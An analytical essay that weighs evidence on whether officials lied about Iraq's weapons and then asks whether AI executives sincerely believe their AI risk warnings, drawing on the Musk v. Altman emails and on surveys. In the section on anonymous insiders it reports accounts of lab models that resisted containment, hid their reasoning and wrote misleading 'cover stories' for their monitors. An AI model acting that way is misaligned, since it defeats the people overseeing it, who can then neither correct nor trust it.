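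In *Misconception 2*, an extract from his memoir published on the War and Decision website, the Pentagon's policy chief, Douglas Feith, says he trusted the CIA on this point, as his colleagues generally did, and thought Iraq already had stocks of both kinds of weapon. His account is easy to accept because so many people outside the government believed the same thing.

However, Feith's office disputed the CIA's conclusions on al-Qaeda and accused the agency of politicizing its own reporting. Feith therefore trusted the CIA when its conclusions were alarming and challenged it when they were reassuring. He may have been sincere both times, but Kaufmann lists this double standard as a sign of threat inflation, and it looks like motivated bias.

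The Week's *Why liberals tell themselves comforting fables about the Iraq War* defends the officials but grants that they sometimes sounded more certain than they were. It rejects the word "lying" because the word suggests they knew Saddam had no weapons. Luban replies that someone who knowingly and egregiously overstates the evidence for a claim is lying, even if he believes the claim. Luban's position fits Mearsheimer's definition better. By granting that officials sometimes sounded more certain than they were, the article also concedes that they misrepresented their own beliefs as well as the intelligence.

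### How September 11 lowered the standard of proof

Robin thinks the argument about lying misses how officials reasoned about danger. He traces the old idea in national security that the worse a threat would be, the less proof a government needs before acting on it. The seventeenth-century French statesman Cardinal Richelieu wrote that in affairs of state "urgent conjecture must sometimes take the place of proof".

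The journalist Ron Suskind described a modern version in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). He reported that Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

Suppose an official thinks an attack with Saddam's weapons would do fifty times as much harm as a war to remove him, and that the war would eliminate the danger. He should then favour war if he puts the chance of such an attack above 2 percent. He would make the same decision at 5 percent as at 95 percent, so he has little reason to find out the actual chance.

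Bush seems to have thought in roughly this way. After the invasion, the journalist Diane Sawyer asked him about the difference between stating as fact that Iraq had the weapons and saying that Saddam could move to acquire them. Bush answered, "So what's the difference?" The distinction may not have mattered much to someone who would have invaded in either case.

But this rule covers only what officials do, so an official who follows it can still tell the public, "We aren't sure, but we can't take the risk." Bush came close to saying this in his January 2003 State of the Union address, when he rejected waiting until the threat was imminent. Robin calls officials "often disarmingly honest" about how they were assessing the danger. The same officials also said "no doubt" and "absolute certainty", which the rule did not require.

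By presenting the threat as established, officials decided for everyone else whether it justified war. Listeners needed the real probability because they might have weighed the costs differently than officials did. Someone who expected the war to be a disaster would have demanded a much higher chance of an attack before supporting it. The agencies also thought an invasion would make Saddam more likely to use his weapons, so war might have increased the danger it was supposed to remove.

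The lower standard of proof therefore explains the overstatement but does not excuse it. Robin, replying to readers who thought he was dignifying what Bush had done, said he had intended the opposite. The lower standard also weakens an argument for the officials' sincerity. If they would have gone to war over a small chance, their decision to go to war does not show that they were sure.

The rule alone also doesn't explain why officials chose Iraq. One of Robin's readers asked why the United States had not gone to war with North Korea, whose weapons programs were much further along. An official could answer that attacking North Korea would bring far greater losses, but he would then be weighing the losses from war against the dangers of not attacking, and would need to know how likely those dangers were.

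### Powell's speech as a test

Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 is a good test of the defence that officials believed what they said, because he worked hard to remove false claims and his own department's analysts recorded their objections.

Powell had about a week to prepare the speech. His chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, recalled in an interview for The Real News Network's *Lawrence Wilkerson* that they asked Rice for more time. She agreed they needed it, but later told them the government had already announced the speech. According to Vanity Fair, Libby had set out the case in what one official called a "Chinese menu" of material, and the White House later supplied 45 more pages on terrorism and human rights.

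Powell and his team went through the draft speech item by item at CIA headquarters, in a review that the National Security Archive calls unprecedented. *Truth and Consequences* (Auster, Mazzetti and Pound, 2003) reports that during a six-hour session on 1 February, he threw several pages in the air and said he was not reading them. Powell had won the right to decide the speech's length and content, according to Woodward's account, cited in Media Matters' *NY Times downplayed Powell's responsibility for false weapons claims in U.N. address* (2005).

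In late January, analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau objected to 38 claims in a draft of Powell's UN speech. His team removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. They dropped a photograph of a man with marks on his arm, which the draft had presented as evidence of biological experiments on people. Someone also cut a line saying the aluminium tubes were so weak that the pressure of Powell's hand would deform them. Engineers at the Energy Department had said this claim was wrong.

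Powell spent days cutting frightening claims from the speech, so he probably wanted to do more than frighten people. The cuts show that he cared whether the speech would withstand scrutiny, but they don't establish that he wanted to describe the evidence fairly. He may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. The analysts themselves sometimes argued against a claim by warning that UN inspectors or other critics would attack it.

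Some of the claims that analysts had disputed stayed in Powell's speech. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares the analysts' memos with what he said. The analysts had called a story about Iraqi agents driving secret files around in cars "highly questionable", but Powell told it anyway. They had also warned that supposed decontamination vehicles were water trucks with legitimate uses. Powell showed the Council a picture of one, called it "a signature item", and said there were "sure signs" of chemical munitions in the bunkers nearby. He also told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources."

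Powell acknowledged the dispute over the aluminium tubes, but said their precision "far exceeds U.S. requirements for comparable rockets". Two days earlier, the analysts had written that the most comparable American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. His staff could have checked this comparison. If Powell had read that memo, he had good reason to suspect that his statement was false. The 28 changes show that his team had used the earlier memo, but not that he personally read every objection in either memo.

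Powell's handling of an intercepted conversation between two Iraqi officers is harder to defend. In the State Department's translation, one officer says he had sent a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". Powell quoted him as saying "clean out all of the areas" and "Make sure there is nothing there." The Intercept cites Woodward's account that Powell decided to add his own interpretation of the intercepts to the script. He may have thought he was clarifying the meaning, but he presented the added words as the officer's, and they made an order to inspect sound like an order to hide something.

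The Intercept also reports that Wilkerson remembered Powell wondering aloud how they would all feel if American troops marched from one end of Iraq to the other and found nothing. This private doubt makes it harder to accept Powell's statement to the Council that there was "no doubt in my mind" about Iraq's nuclear programme. He may still have believed the case, because a person can be fairly confident and still worry about being wrong.

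Wilkerson said Powell had decided to leave out the alleged links to al-Qaeda, but then CIA officials produced a "bombshell" report at the last moment. Common Dreams' *Colin Powell Got Snookered at CIA* (2009) adds that the information was more than a year old and had apparently come from torture. If Wilkerson is right, Powell changed his mind because of what looked like new evidence, although he had little time to check it.

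Nobody had told Powell about the doubts over Curveball, and the State Department's analysts had not challenged the claim about mobile laboratories. In 2005 he said it had "devastated" him that some intelligence officials had known certain sources were bad and not spoken up. His complaint is fair for the laboratories but not for the tubes or the trucks, because his own analysts had challenged those claims in writing.

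Powell probably believed that Iraq had the weapons, and he took more care over the evidence than most of his colleagues. The Intercept goes too far in treating his whole speech as conscious deception. But he did present the evidence unfairly, by altering a quotation and by assuring the Council that solid sources supported claims his own analysts had called weak.

### How far Saddam misled observers

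Another defence is that Saddam behaved as if he had something to hide. On the day of Powell's speech, Cirincione accepted that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors but did not think this justified a war (*Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, 2003). Leffler argues that Bush would have been less tempted to invade if Saddam had invited the inspectors to return in 2001, had not gloated over the September 11 attacks and had cooperated fully.

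Duelfer thought Saddam had bluffed to deter Iran, and Mearsheimer disagreed. Scholars who have since used Iraqi records mostly describe something more complicated than a bluff.

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's leaders did not know how much of their past cheating to admit. Full disclosure might have ended the sanctions, but it might also have brought more punishment for the earlier lies. Even when they decided to cooperate, they had trouble getting frightened subordinates to do so consistently. The journalist Steve Coll, who drew on recordings of Saddam's meetings for *The Achilles Trap* (2024), adds that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no weapons, so he thought the American accusations were a pretext and saw little point in disproving them.

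If they are right, observers who saw concealment were often correct, but Iraq was hiding evidence of past weapons, not a current arsenal. According to an Iraq Survey Group passage quoted in The Intercept, on 25 January 2003 an Iraqi official told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units had no WMD. He warned them that the government would hold them responsible if inspectors found any. The commanders then set up committees to make sure their units kept no evidence of old weapons. An American listening to their conversations could easily have concluded that they were covering something up, and in a sense they were. The CIA later subtitled its own study of the mistake "Iraq's Reaction to Inspections Created Picture of Deception".

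This makes it much easier to accept that officials were sincere, whether or not Saddam meant to bluff. It excuses what they believed in the summer of 2002 better than what they still believed in March 2003, after months of inspections. By then some officials had made it almost impossible for Saddam to satisfy them. Stieb writes that Cheney and Rumsfeld argued that the inspectors' job was to verify whether Iraq's leaders had had "a change of heart", which they thought Saddam incapable of. Cheney also told the chief UN inspector that the administration would "not hesitate to discredit" him if his reports contradicted what it believed.

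## Which evidence separates a lie from an error

Some of the people who disagree about Iraq are answering different questions, and Jervis considered two of them. He thought officials sincerely believed that Saddam had active weapons programmes. But in a review of Tenet's and Feith's memoirs, quoted by the Cato Institute, he asked whether those officials had been honest about their reasons for war. According to Feith, Saddam would have remained an intolerable threat even if he had cooperated with the inspectors and shown that he had no active programmes. Jervis concluded that if Feith described the policy correctly, the administration "lied to the American people about why they needed to go to war".

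### Where the verdicts part

People disagree partly because they judge different speakers. The WMD Commission found the analysts sincere, which is compatible with Mearsheimer's accusation that the officials lied.

People also judge different claims. An official might be honest about the weapons but dishonest about al-Qaeda, the strength of the evidence or his own plans. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of the Chilcot report, adds the timing of the danger, which most verdicts leave out. He argues that Bush and Blair did not mislead the public about the danger they saw, only about how soon they expected it. Internal documents show that neither government expected Saddam to ally with terrorists in the near future, though both feared it in the long run.

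Much of the remaining difficulty is in defining "lie". *Lying and certainty* (Marsili 2018) proposes that a speaker lies only if he thinks his statement is more likely to be false than true. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq has chemical weapons. By this rule, he isn't lying if he says "Iraq has chemical weapons", but he is lying if he says "I am certain that Iraq has them", because he knows he isn't certain.

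Scholars also disagree about whether only explicit statements can be lies, as an overview by Marsili explains. Mearsheimer counts false implications too, so he can call Cheney's hints about September 11 a lie. Someone with a stricter definition would call them misleading.

Settling these points resolves several disagreements. The Week and Luban disagreed about the word "lying", but both accepted that officials had sometimes sounded too certain. The Senate committee's finding that intelligence "substantiated" the biological claims also doesn't conflict with the WMD Commission's finding that the intelligence was worthless, because only the commission was checking whether the analysts were right.

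Other disagreements are about facts. Jervis and Rovner disagree about how far pressure from officials made the analysts too certain. Nobody has established what Hadley remembered of the CIA's warnings by January 2003, or whether Blair noticed how far his foreword went beyond the assessments. Historians still argue about when Bush decided on war. Leffler thinks Bush might have settled for disarmament. In the reviews by Costigliola and colleagues, the political scientist Megan Stewart doubts this because Bush refused the inspectors more time just as they were making progress.

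### How well each kind of evidence works

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A speaker who made a false claim about weapons may have been honestly mistaken, may have believed the claim but overstated it, or may have disbelieved it. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how well they separate these explanations. The ratings are rough judgments based on the Iraq case.

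| Kind of evidence | Honest error or overstatement? | Overstatement or disbelief? | Iraq example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records set against public statements | Strong | Strong | Scarlett's note on what a dossier about Iraq alone would obscure |
| Successive drafts | Strong | Weak | The dossier's firmer wording on weapons production |
| Response to contrary findings | Moderate | Moderate | No reassessment in early 2003, and surprise after the invasion |
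| Costly conduct | None | Moderate | Protective suits for the troops |
| Timing of changes | Moderate | Weak | The larger estimate of the chemical stockpile |
| Agreement by people with no stake | Weak | Moderate | Intelligence services of countries that opposed the war |
| Participants' testimony | Weak | Weak | Leffler's interviews |

Private records rank first mainly because they can show what a speaker knew or intended.

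The most damaging discovery would be a private note in which a leader doubted that the weapons existed. Similarly, if leaders had cut the inspections short because they thought the inspectors would clear Saddam, Jervis writes, evidence of this "would have been major news". He found none in the Chilcot report, though he had not read every word of it. Chilcot had seen Blair's private notes to Bush, so the lack of such evidence counts heavily against the idea that Blair disbelieved the weapons claims. It counts for less with Bush, because most of the American records are still secret.

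A conflict between a speech and the records is weaker evidence of a lie if nobody can show that the speaker knew what was in the records. In his August 2002 speech, Cheney said the administration had learned of Saddam's renewed nuclear efforts partly from Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected in 1995. The Intercept's *Trump Is Right, Bush Lied* (2016) points out that Kamil's statements in 1995 had indicated the opposite, and calls Cheney's claim a lie. Cheney misused Kamil's testimony, but the speech does not show whether he knew what Kamil had said or was repeating a speechwriter's mistake.

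Readers can detect some overstatement without secret records. *Justifying the War in Iraq*, an essay on the administration's use of evidence, argues that a careful reader could see that the administration's public statements did not justify its confidence.

Successive drafts show overstatement almost as well as private records do. But they are poor evidence of whether the writer believed the claim, because someone who is sure of a case may cut a caveat as readily as someone who thinks it is false.

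The intelligence agencies' failure to reassess their estimates after contrary findings before the invasion counts against honest error. But it is only weak evidence that they disbelieved those estimates, because people who are sure they are right also ignore contrary findings.

The analysts were surprised when no weapons stocks were found after the invasion, which is evidence that they had believed the stocks existed. The political scientist James Lebovic, another of the reviewers in Costigliola and colleagues, makes a similar argument about officials. He writes that if they had mainly feared the weapons Iraq might build later, they could have said loudly that existing stocks were never the only reason for war. Instead they blamed others and hoped the CIA would take the blame, which suggests to him that the stocks had mattered inside the administration. This is only modest evidence that the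 officials were sincere, because officials who had lied would also have wanted someone to blame.

Making a sacrifice to act on a claim is good evidence of belief when someone who disbelieved the claim would not have made it. Lebovic thinks the neglect of suspected weapons sites could be evidence of disbelief, but Jervis argued that poor planning may explain it.

The date when someone's position changed is hard to interpret if several possible causes occurred around the same time. Kaufmann notes that in February 2001 Powell was confident that Iraq could be contained. Two years later, after the September 11 attacks, Powell told the Security Council that leaving Saddam with the weapons for "a few more months or years" was not an option. He may have been helping to sell a war, or the attacks may have changed his mind about how much risk was tolerable. A date is more informative when only one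 possible cause was present, as when CIA analysts adopted the centrifuge theory in 2001, before the campaign for war.

If people who had nothing to gain from the war agreed with the officials' claims, that is evidence that the officials were sincere. The evidence is weaker if those people relied on the same sources or did not all agree. Bush said in a 2004 debate, "We all thought there was weapons there," but the Center for American Progress's *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* reviews statements by officials and reporters and finds that not everyone agreed.

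Participants' testimony ranks last because officials would claim to have been sincere whether or not they were. Jervis adds that even an introspective person motivated to be accurate cannot say how he would have acted on different information. Bush's statement that he would have invaded anyway is therefore weak evidence. The historian Richard Immerman was shocked by how favorably Bush's officials remembered their later decision to send more troops to Iraq. He considers the memos they wrote for the incoming Obama administration far more credible than their recollections.

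Testimony is more useful when it hurts the witness's own side. Feith's account of the reasons for war does this, but he may have mistaken his own reasons for Bush's.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Each kind of evidence is consistent with at least two explanations, so it helps to combine them. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates about Iraq. Suppose someone initially considers honest error, overstatement and disbelief equally likely. She then learns that a leader's government protected its troops against chemical weapons, and that the leader left out the analysts' caveats in public.

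| Explanation | Chance of troop protection | Chance of dropped caveats | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | about 9% |
| Overstatement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | about 74% |
| Disbelief | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | about 16% |

She multiplies the two chances in each row, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.97. The results add up to 99 percent because of rounding. Overstatement is by far the most probable explanation because it is the only one under which both facts were likely.

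This result depends heavily on the assumed 0.2 chance that the troops would have had protection if the leader had disbelieved in the weapons. Commanders might have ordered protection whatever their leaders believed. If she raises the figure to 0.6, honest error falls to about 7 percent and overstatement to about 56 percent, while disbelief rises to about 37 percent. Overstatement remains eight times as likely as honest error, because leaders who believed in the weapons would have protected the troops whether or not they overstated the evidence. Doubts about what the suits prove therefore make disbelief more likely, but they are no reason to think the leader described the evidence fairly.

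She multiplies the chances, so she assumes that the two facts are independent under each explanation. For example, she assumes that a disbelieving leader who protected the troops was no more likely to drop caveats than one who didn't protect them. This could easily be wrong, since a cynical leader might do both to make the threat look real. If every disbeliever who ordered protection also dropped the caveats, the probability of disbelief would rise from about 16 to about 20 percent in the original example.

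Repeated statements are a bigger problem. If one speechwriter leaves the same caveat out of two speeches, the second speech adds very little evidence. If the first speech makes overstatement eight times as likely as honest error, counting the second as independent evidence would raise that to 64 times.

### The records that would settle the dispute

Most of the important British records seem to be open. Jervis thinks there is probably nothing left to disclose except some details about intelligence sources. Britain's National Archives has since released more files on the war. According to Straight Arrow News' *George W. Bush saw Iraq War as ‘crusade,’ declassified British reports say*, British diplomats privately doubted American claims that the war would be short and cheap. These files contain more about how Bush saw the war than about whether he or Blair believed in the weapons. The main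 uncertainty about Blair is what he noticed when he read his assessments, and perhaps no document records that.

American records could settle more. The President's Daily Brief and any notes Bush's briefers kept might show whether someone told him about the dispute over the tubes or the CIA's objections to the uranium claim. Rice's and Hadley's copies of the CIA's memos might have marks showing who read them. Records of Bush's meetings in the winter of 2002–03 might show whether he was still willing to avoid war when he said he was.

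Much of this material probably exists. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Textual Materials* describes a collection of 70 million pages, including Rice's files, those of the National Security Council and the records of the WMD Commission. Researchers have asked for some of the most relevant papers. One of the library's lists of requests includes Blair's notes to Bush about the war and Rice's files on Iraq from January 2001 to March 2003, and another includes the meeting between Bush and Blair on 31 January 2003. A request's appearance on these lists does not mean the library has released the records. In 2023 Immerman and Leffler agreed that most of the archives were still classified.

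The documents released so far don't settle the main questions. A partly redacted version of the October 2002 estimate became public twelve years after the invasion. Mic's *The CIA Just Released the Documents That George W. Bush Used* called it further proof that Bush and his aides had "purposefully" exaggerated the danger. But the estimate shows only what analysts wrote, so it is evidence of exaggeration but doesn't show that the exaggeration was deliberate. A finding aid from the George W. Bush Presidential Library also lists a declassified summary of conclusions from 19 March 2003, the day before the invasion, which is too late to show how Bush reached his decision.

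Other records are coming out slowly, often because a researcher asked about something else. In 2026 the National Archives proposed opening thousands of emails in response to a request about Japan's government, the Iraq war and the privatization of Japan's postal service. Immerman explains that documents without sensitive information become eligible for automatic declassification after ten to 25 years, so those from 2002 will be eligible by 2027. Sensitive papers can stay secret for longer. The State Department must publish its official documentary history within 30 years of the events, so its history of the approach to war is due by 2032 or 2033, but it has rarely met the 30-year deadline.

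Even a complete archive might not show when Bush decided on war. Jervis notes that neither government debated the decision at a formal, fully briefed meeting of its highest body, so there may be no minutes of the most important discussion.

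## What private records show about AI risk claims

Historians can compare Blair's private notes to Bush with what he told the public. The nearest equivalent for the claim that advanced AI is dangerous is a set of emails from a lawsuit between the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They are good evidence that the founders took the danger seriously before they had anything to sell. But the emails concern one company, and most are at least eight years old.

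People who warn about AI have different things to gain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose lab xAI is now part of SpaceX, all build the systems they warn about. Some of their employees also warn about AI, often anonymously. Academics and campaigners usually have no AI product to sell, though they may have reputations or donations at stake.

### The accusations of exaggeration

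On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests, for example through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

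Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rebutted the charge, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

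Sacks's accusation is about motive. Even if Anthropic would profit from regulation, Clark could still be afraid, just as officials could have wanted Saddam gone for other reasons and still believed he had the weapons. Likewise, Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, shows what rules the company wants, but Anthropic might ask for the same rules out of either fear or greed.

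Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This account is second-hand, and its sources are anonymous. If Amodei did say it, he is very ambitious, but he also believes AI will be extraordinarily powerful, as his warnings assume.

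A related charge is that the warnings are marketing, because a product that could do terrible harm sounds powerful. One reply is that a company trying to sell more would not ask to slow down, though a company gives up much less by asking for a slowdown than by slowing down alone. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman agreed with him that weekend. Stocks slipped the following Monday at the prospect of less building, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

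Whether Amodei described his evidence fairly depends partly on his wording. He wrote in his essay that his "worry" was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He presented this alarming claim as a worry about the future, whereas Cheney said there was "no doubt" about weapons that supposedly already existed. Amodei also gave a timeframe, so people can check by September 2027 whether AI agents have become that capable.

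President Trump went further than Sacks. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, backed him. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in more building. The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

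A claim is a hoax only if the people making it know it is false. Trump offered no evidence that Amodei or Altman privately disbelieved their own claims about AI risk. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is a better argument for their sincerity than against it, because people rarely invent a danger to bring ruinous regulation on themselves. It also conflicts with Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants regulation because the company would benefit.

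Four days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs are right, that would be little evidence of whether the companies believed their risk claims, because competitors who are sincerely afraid can still make an illegal agreement.

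### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. He left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of putting profit ahead of safety. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case made many of the founders' private messages public, but the verdict on timing did not settle whether they had meant what they said about safety.

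On 25 May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

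These emails are a problem for anyone who applies Sacks's theory to OpenAI, because Altman favoured regulation in private before he had an AI company for it to protect. However, he was also asking Musk for help. Musk was very rich and had long voiced fears about AI, so Altman had a reason to sound worried even in private emails.

Musk had less reason to pretend. In November 2015 he told Altman he would give the lab whatever time was useful, even if that left less for Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists this email and one from April 2016, in which Musk told Huang that OpenAI was trying to develop safe AI and was "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". In another 2016 email, quoted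 in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he said Google's lab DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Much of this private fear was about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he had feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure that could make Musk a dictator. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation".

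In those messages, the founders were arguing about shares and board seats and had no public audience to frighten, so it is hard to explain why they would have kept up a pretence about AGI. The messages also support Altman's testimony of 12 May 2026, reported in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), that the founders felt no single person should control AGI. On its own, that testimony would have been weak evidence, because Altman was defending himself in court.

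The messages are weaker evidence that the founders expected AI to escape human control. Someone can be terrified of what Google might do with a powerful AI while assuming Google could switch it off. Musk's phrase "existential threat" could refer to either danger.

Their fears were also convenient, because each founder tended to see the danger in someone else's control of AGI, which gave him a reason to build it himself. According to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI's Joshua Achiam testified about a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because another company might build it first and misuse it. By December 2018 Musk was complaining that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". He may have been entirely sincere, but motivated bias would produce this kind of belief.

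Some of their private predictions were badly wrong, which also suggests sincerity. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. He added that, with the right algorithm, there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. OpenAI itself published the email (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever was arguing for more money, so he had a reason to be optimistic, but he was writing to colleagues who knew the field.

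### Evidence about candour

Other parts of the court record concern whether the founders were open about their plans and safeguards. In January 2016 Hassabis complained to Musk that promoting open-source AI was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever then told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." A month earlier, Altman had written of "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" in his draft of the launch announcement.

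Someone who joined or praised OpenAI because of its openness would have wanted to know this. Like Bush's claim in March 2003 that he had not decided on war, the exchange raises doubts about what the speakers intended to do, but it does not suggest that they had invented the danger.

In a more recent video deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. Murati now runs a rival company, but she was testifying under oath. If she is right, Altman misled a colleague about a safety check. That affects how far to trust his assurances, but it doesn't show how dangerous he thought the model was.

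The exhibits are not a fair sample of what the founders wrote. OpenAI's lawyers picked messages that made Musk look power-hungry, and Musk's side picked ones that made OpenAI look greedy. Musk's case depended on the safety mission having once been real, and OpenAI maintains that it still is, so neither side had much reason to look for a message in which the founders agreed that the danger was exaggerated.

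### What insiders say anonymously

The best recent evidence about employees is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, they said, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

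This is good evidence that alarm inside the companies is real. Employees who thought the warnings were a marketing trick would be unlikely to debate whether to stop making the product. But people who talk to a reporter, even anonymously, are trying to influence someone. Mills's sources were also not a random sample, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it.

The report is less clear about whether the companies describe their evidence fairly. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety. Yet the leaders have said alarming things under their own names. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and in September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Outsiders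 lack the details of the internal tests.

A risk warning in Anthropic's 2026 securities filings is weak evidence that executives believe it, even though legal liability for false statements might make the filings seem more trustworthy than an interview. That liability makes it risky to hide a known danger, but it also encourages lawyers to list every danger that might one day cost shareholders money, whether or not executives worry about it. An omission could be more revealing, if a private document later showed that executives had feared something they left out.

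For academics, the closest thing to a private record is an anonymous survey. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15 percent of those invited. The survey included a question on how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent.

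Nobody could gain money or fame from an anonymous answer, so the survey suggests that concern among researchers was mostly sincere. It also gives a rough standard for reporting expert opinion fairly. In 2023 it would have been wrong to say either that most experts expected a catastrophe or that they dismissed the idea. But worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and the answers are now three years old.

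Individual academics are harder to judge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk, at $5,000 an hour, about the dangers of AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Three years earlier he had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI research, so the fee does not explain his views.

### What people gave up, and what they kept building

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. Someone who thought the danger from AI was invented would have had little reason to take that risk.

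The leaders' sacrifices are less impressive. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, a small part of his fortune. In August 2018 Altman told Musk he planned to take no shares in OpenAI's new for-profit arm because he liked being "completely unconflicted". That is some evidence that greed didn't motivate him, but he could have turned down shares without being afraid of AI. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, which would have set it back against its rivals.

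Critics reply that people who really feared AI would not build it. Musk was launching xAI when he signed a March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reported that the judge in his lawsuit against OpenAI called it "ironic" that he would create a company in the same field "despite these risks".

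Altman's email of May 2015 shows why building AI is poor evidence that the builder doesn't believe it is dangerous. If he thought somebody would build it anyway, he had a reason to try to get there first, however dangerous he thought it was. Someone who thought it was harmless would have built it too. Altman gave this reason before OpenAI existed, so he did not make it up later to excuse a profitable business, but it may still have been a rationalization for something he already wanted to do.

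In July 2026 Musk said that the plan may have backfired, because founding OpenAI had sped up the race he had hoped to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). This reflects badly on his judgment, so it is more believable than most of what he says about his motives, although he was still running an AI company when he said it.

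### The charge that insiders understate the danger

Some critics make the opposite accusation. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, argued in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that many people working on AI safety hid how worried they were. According to the essay, these people privately wanted the race to build AGI to stop but publicly backed milder measures, because they thought they would lose influence if they were bluntly honest.

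If Leahy and Alfour were right, the people they accused gave the public a distorted picture by leaving out fears that would have made AI look more dangerous. The distortion over Iraq was in the opposite direction, because officials left out doubts that would have made Saddam look less dangerous. Leahy and Alfour's accusation relied heavily on private conversations, which readers could not check.

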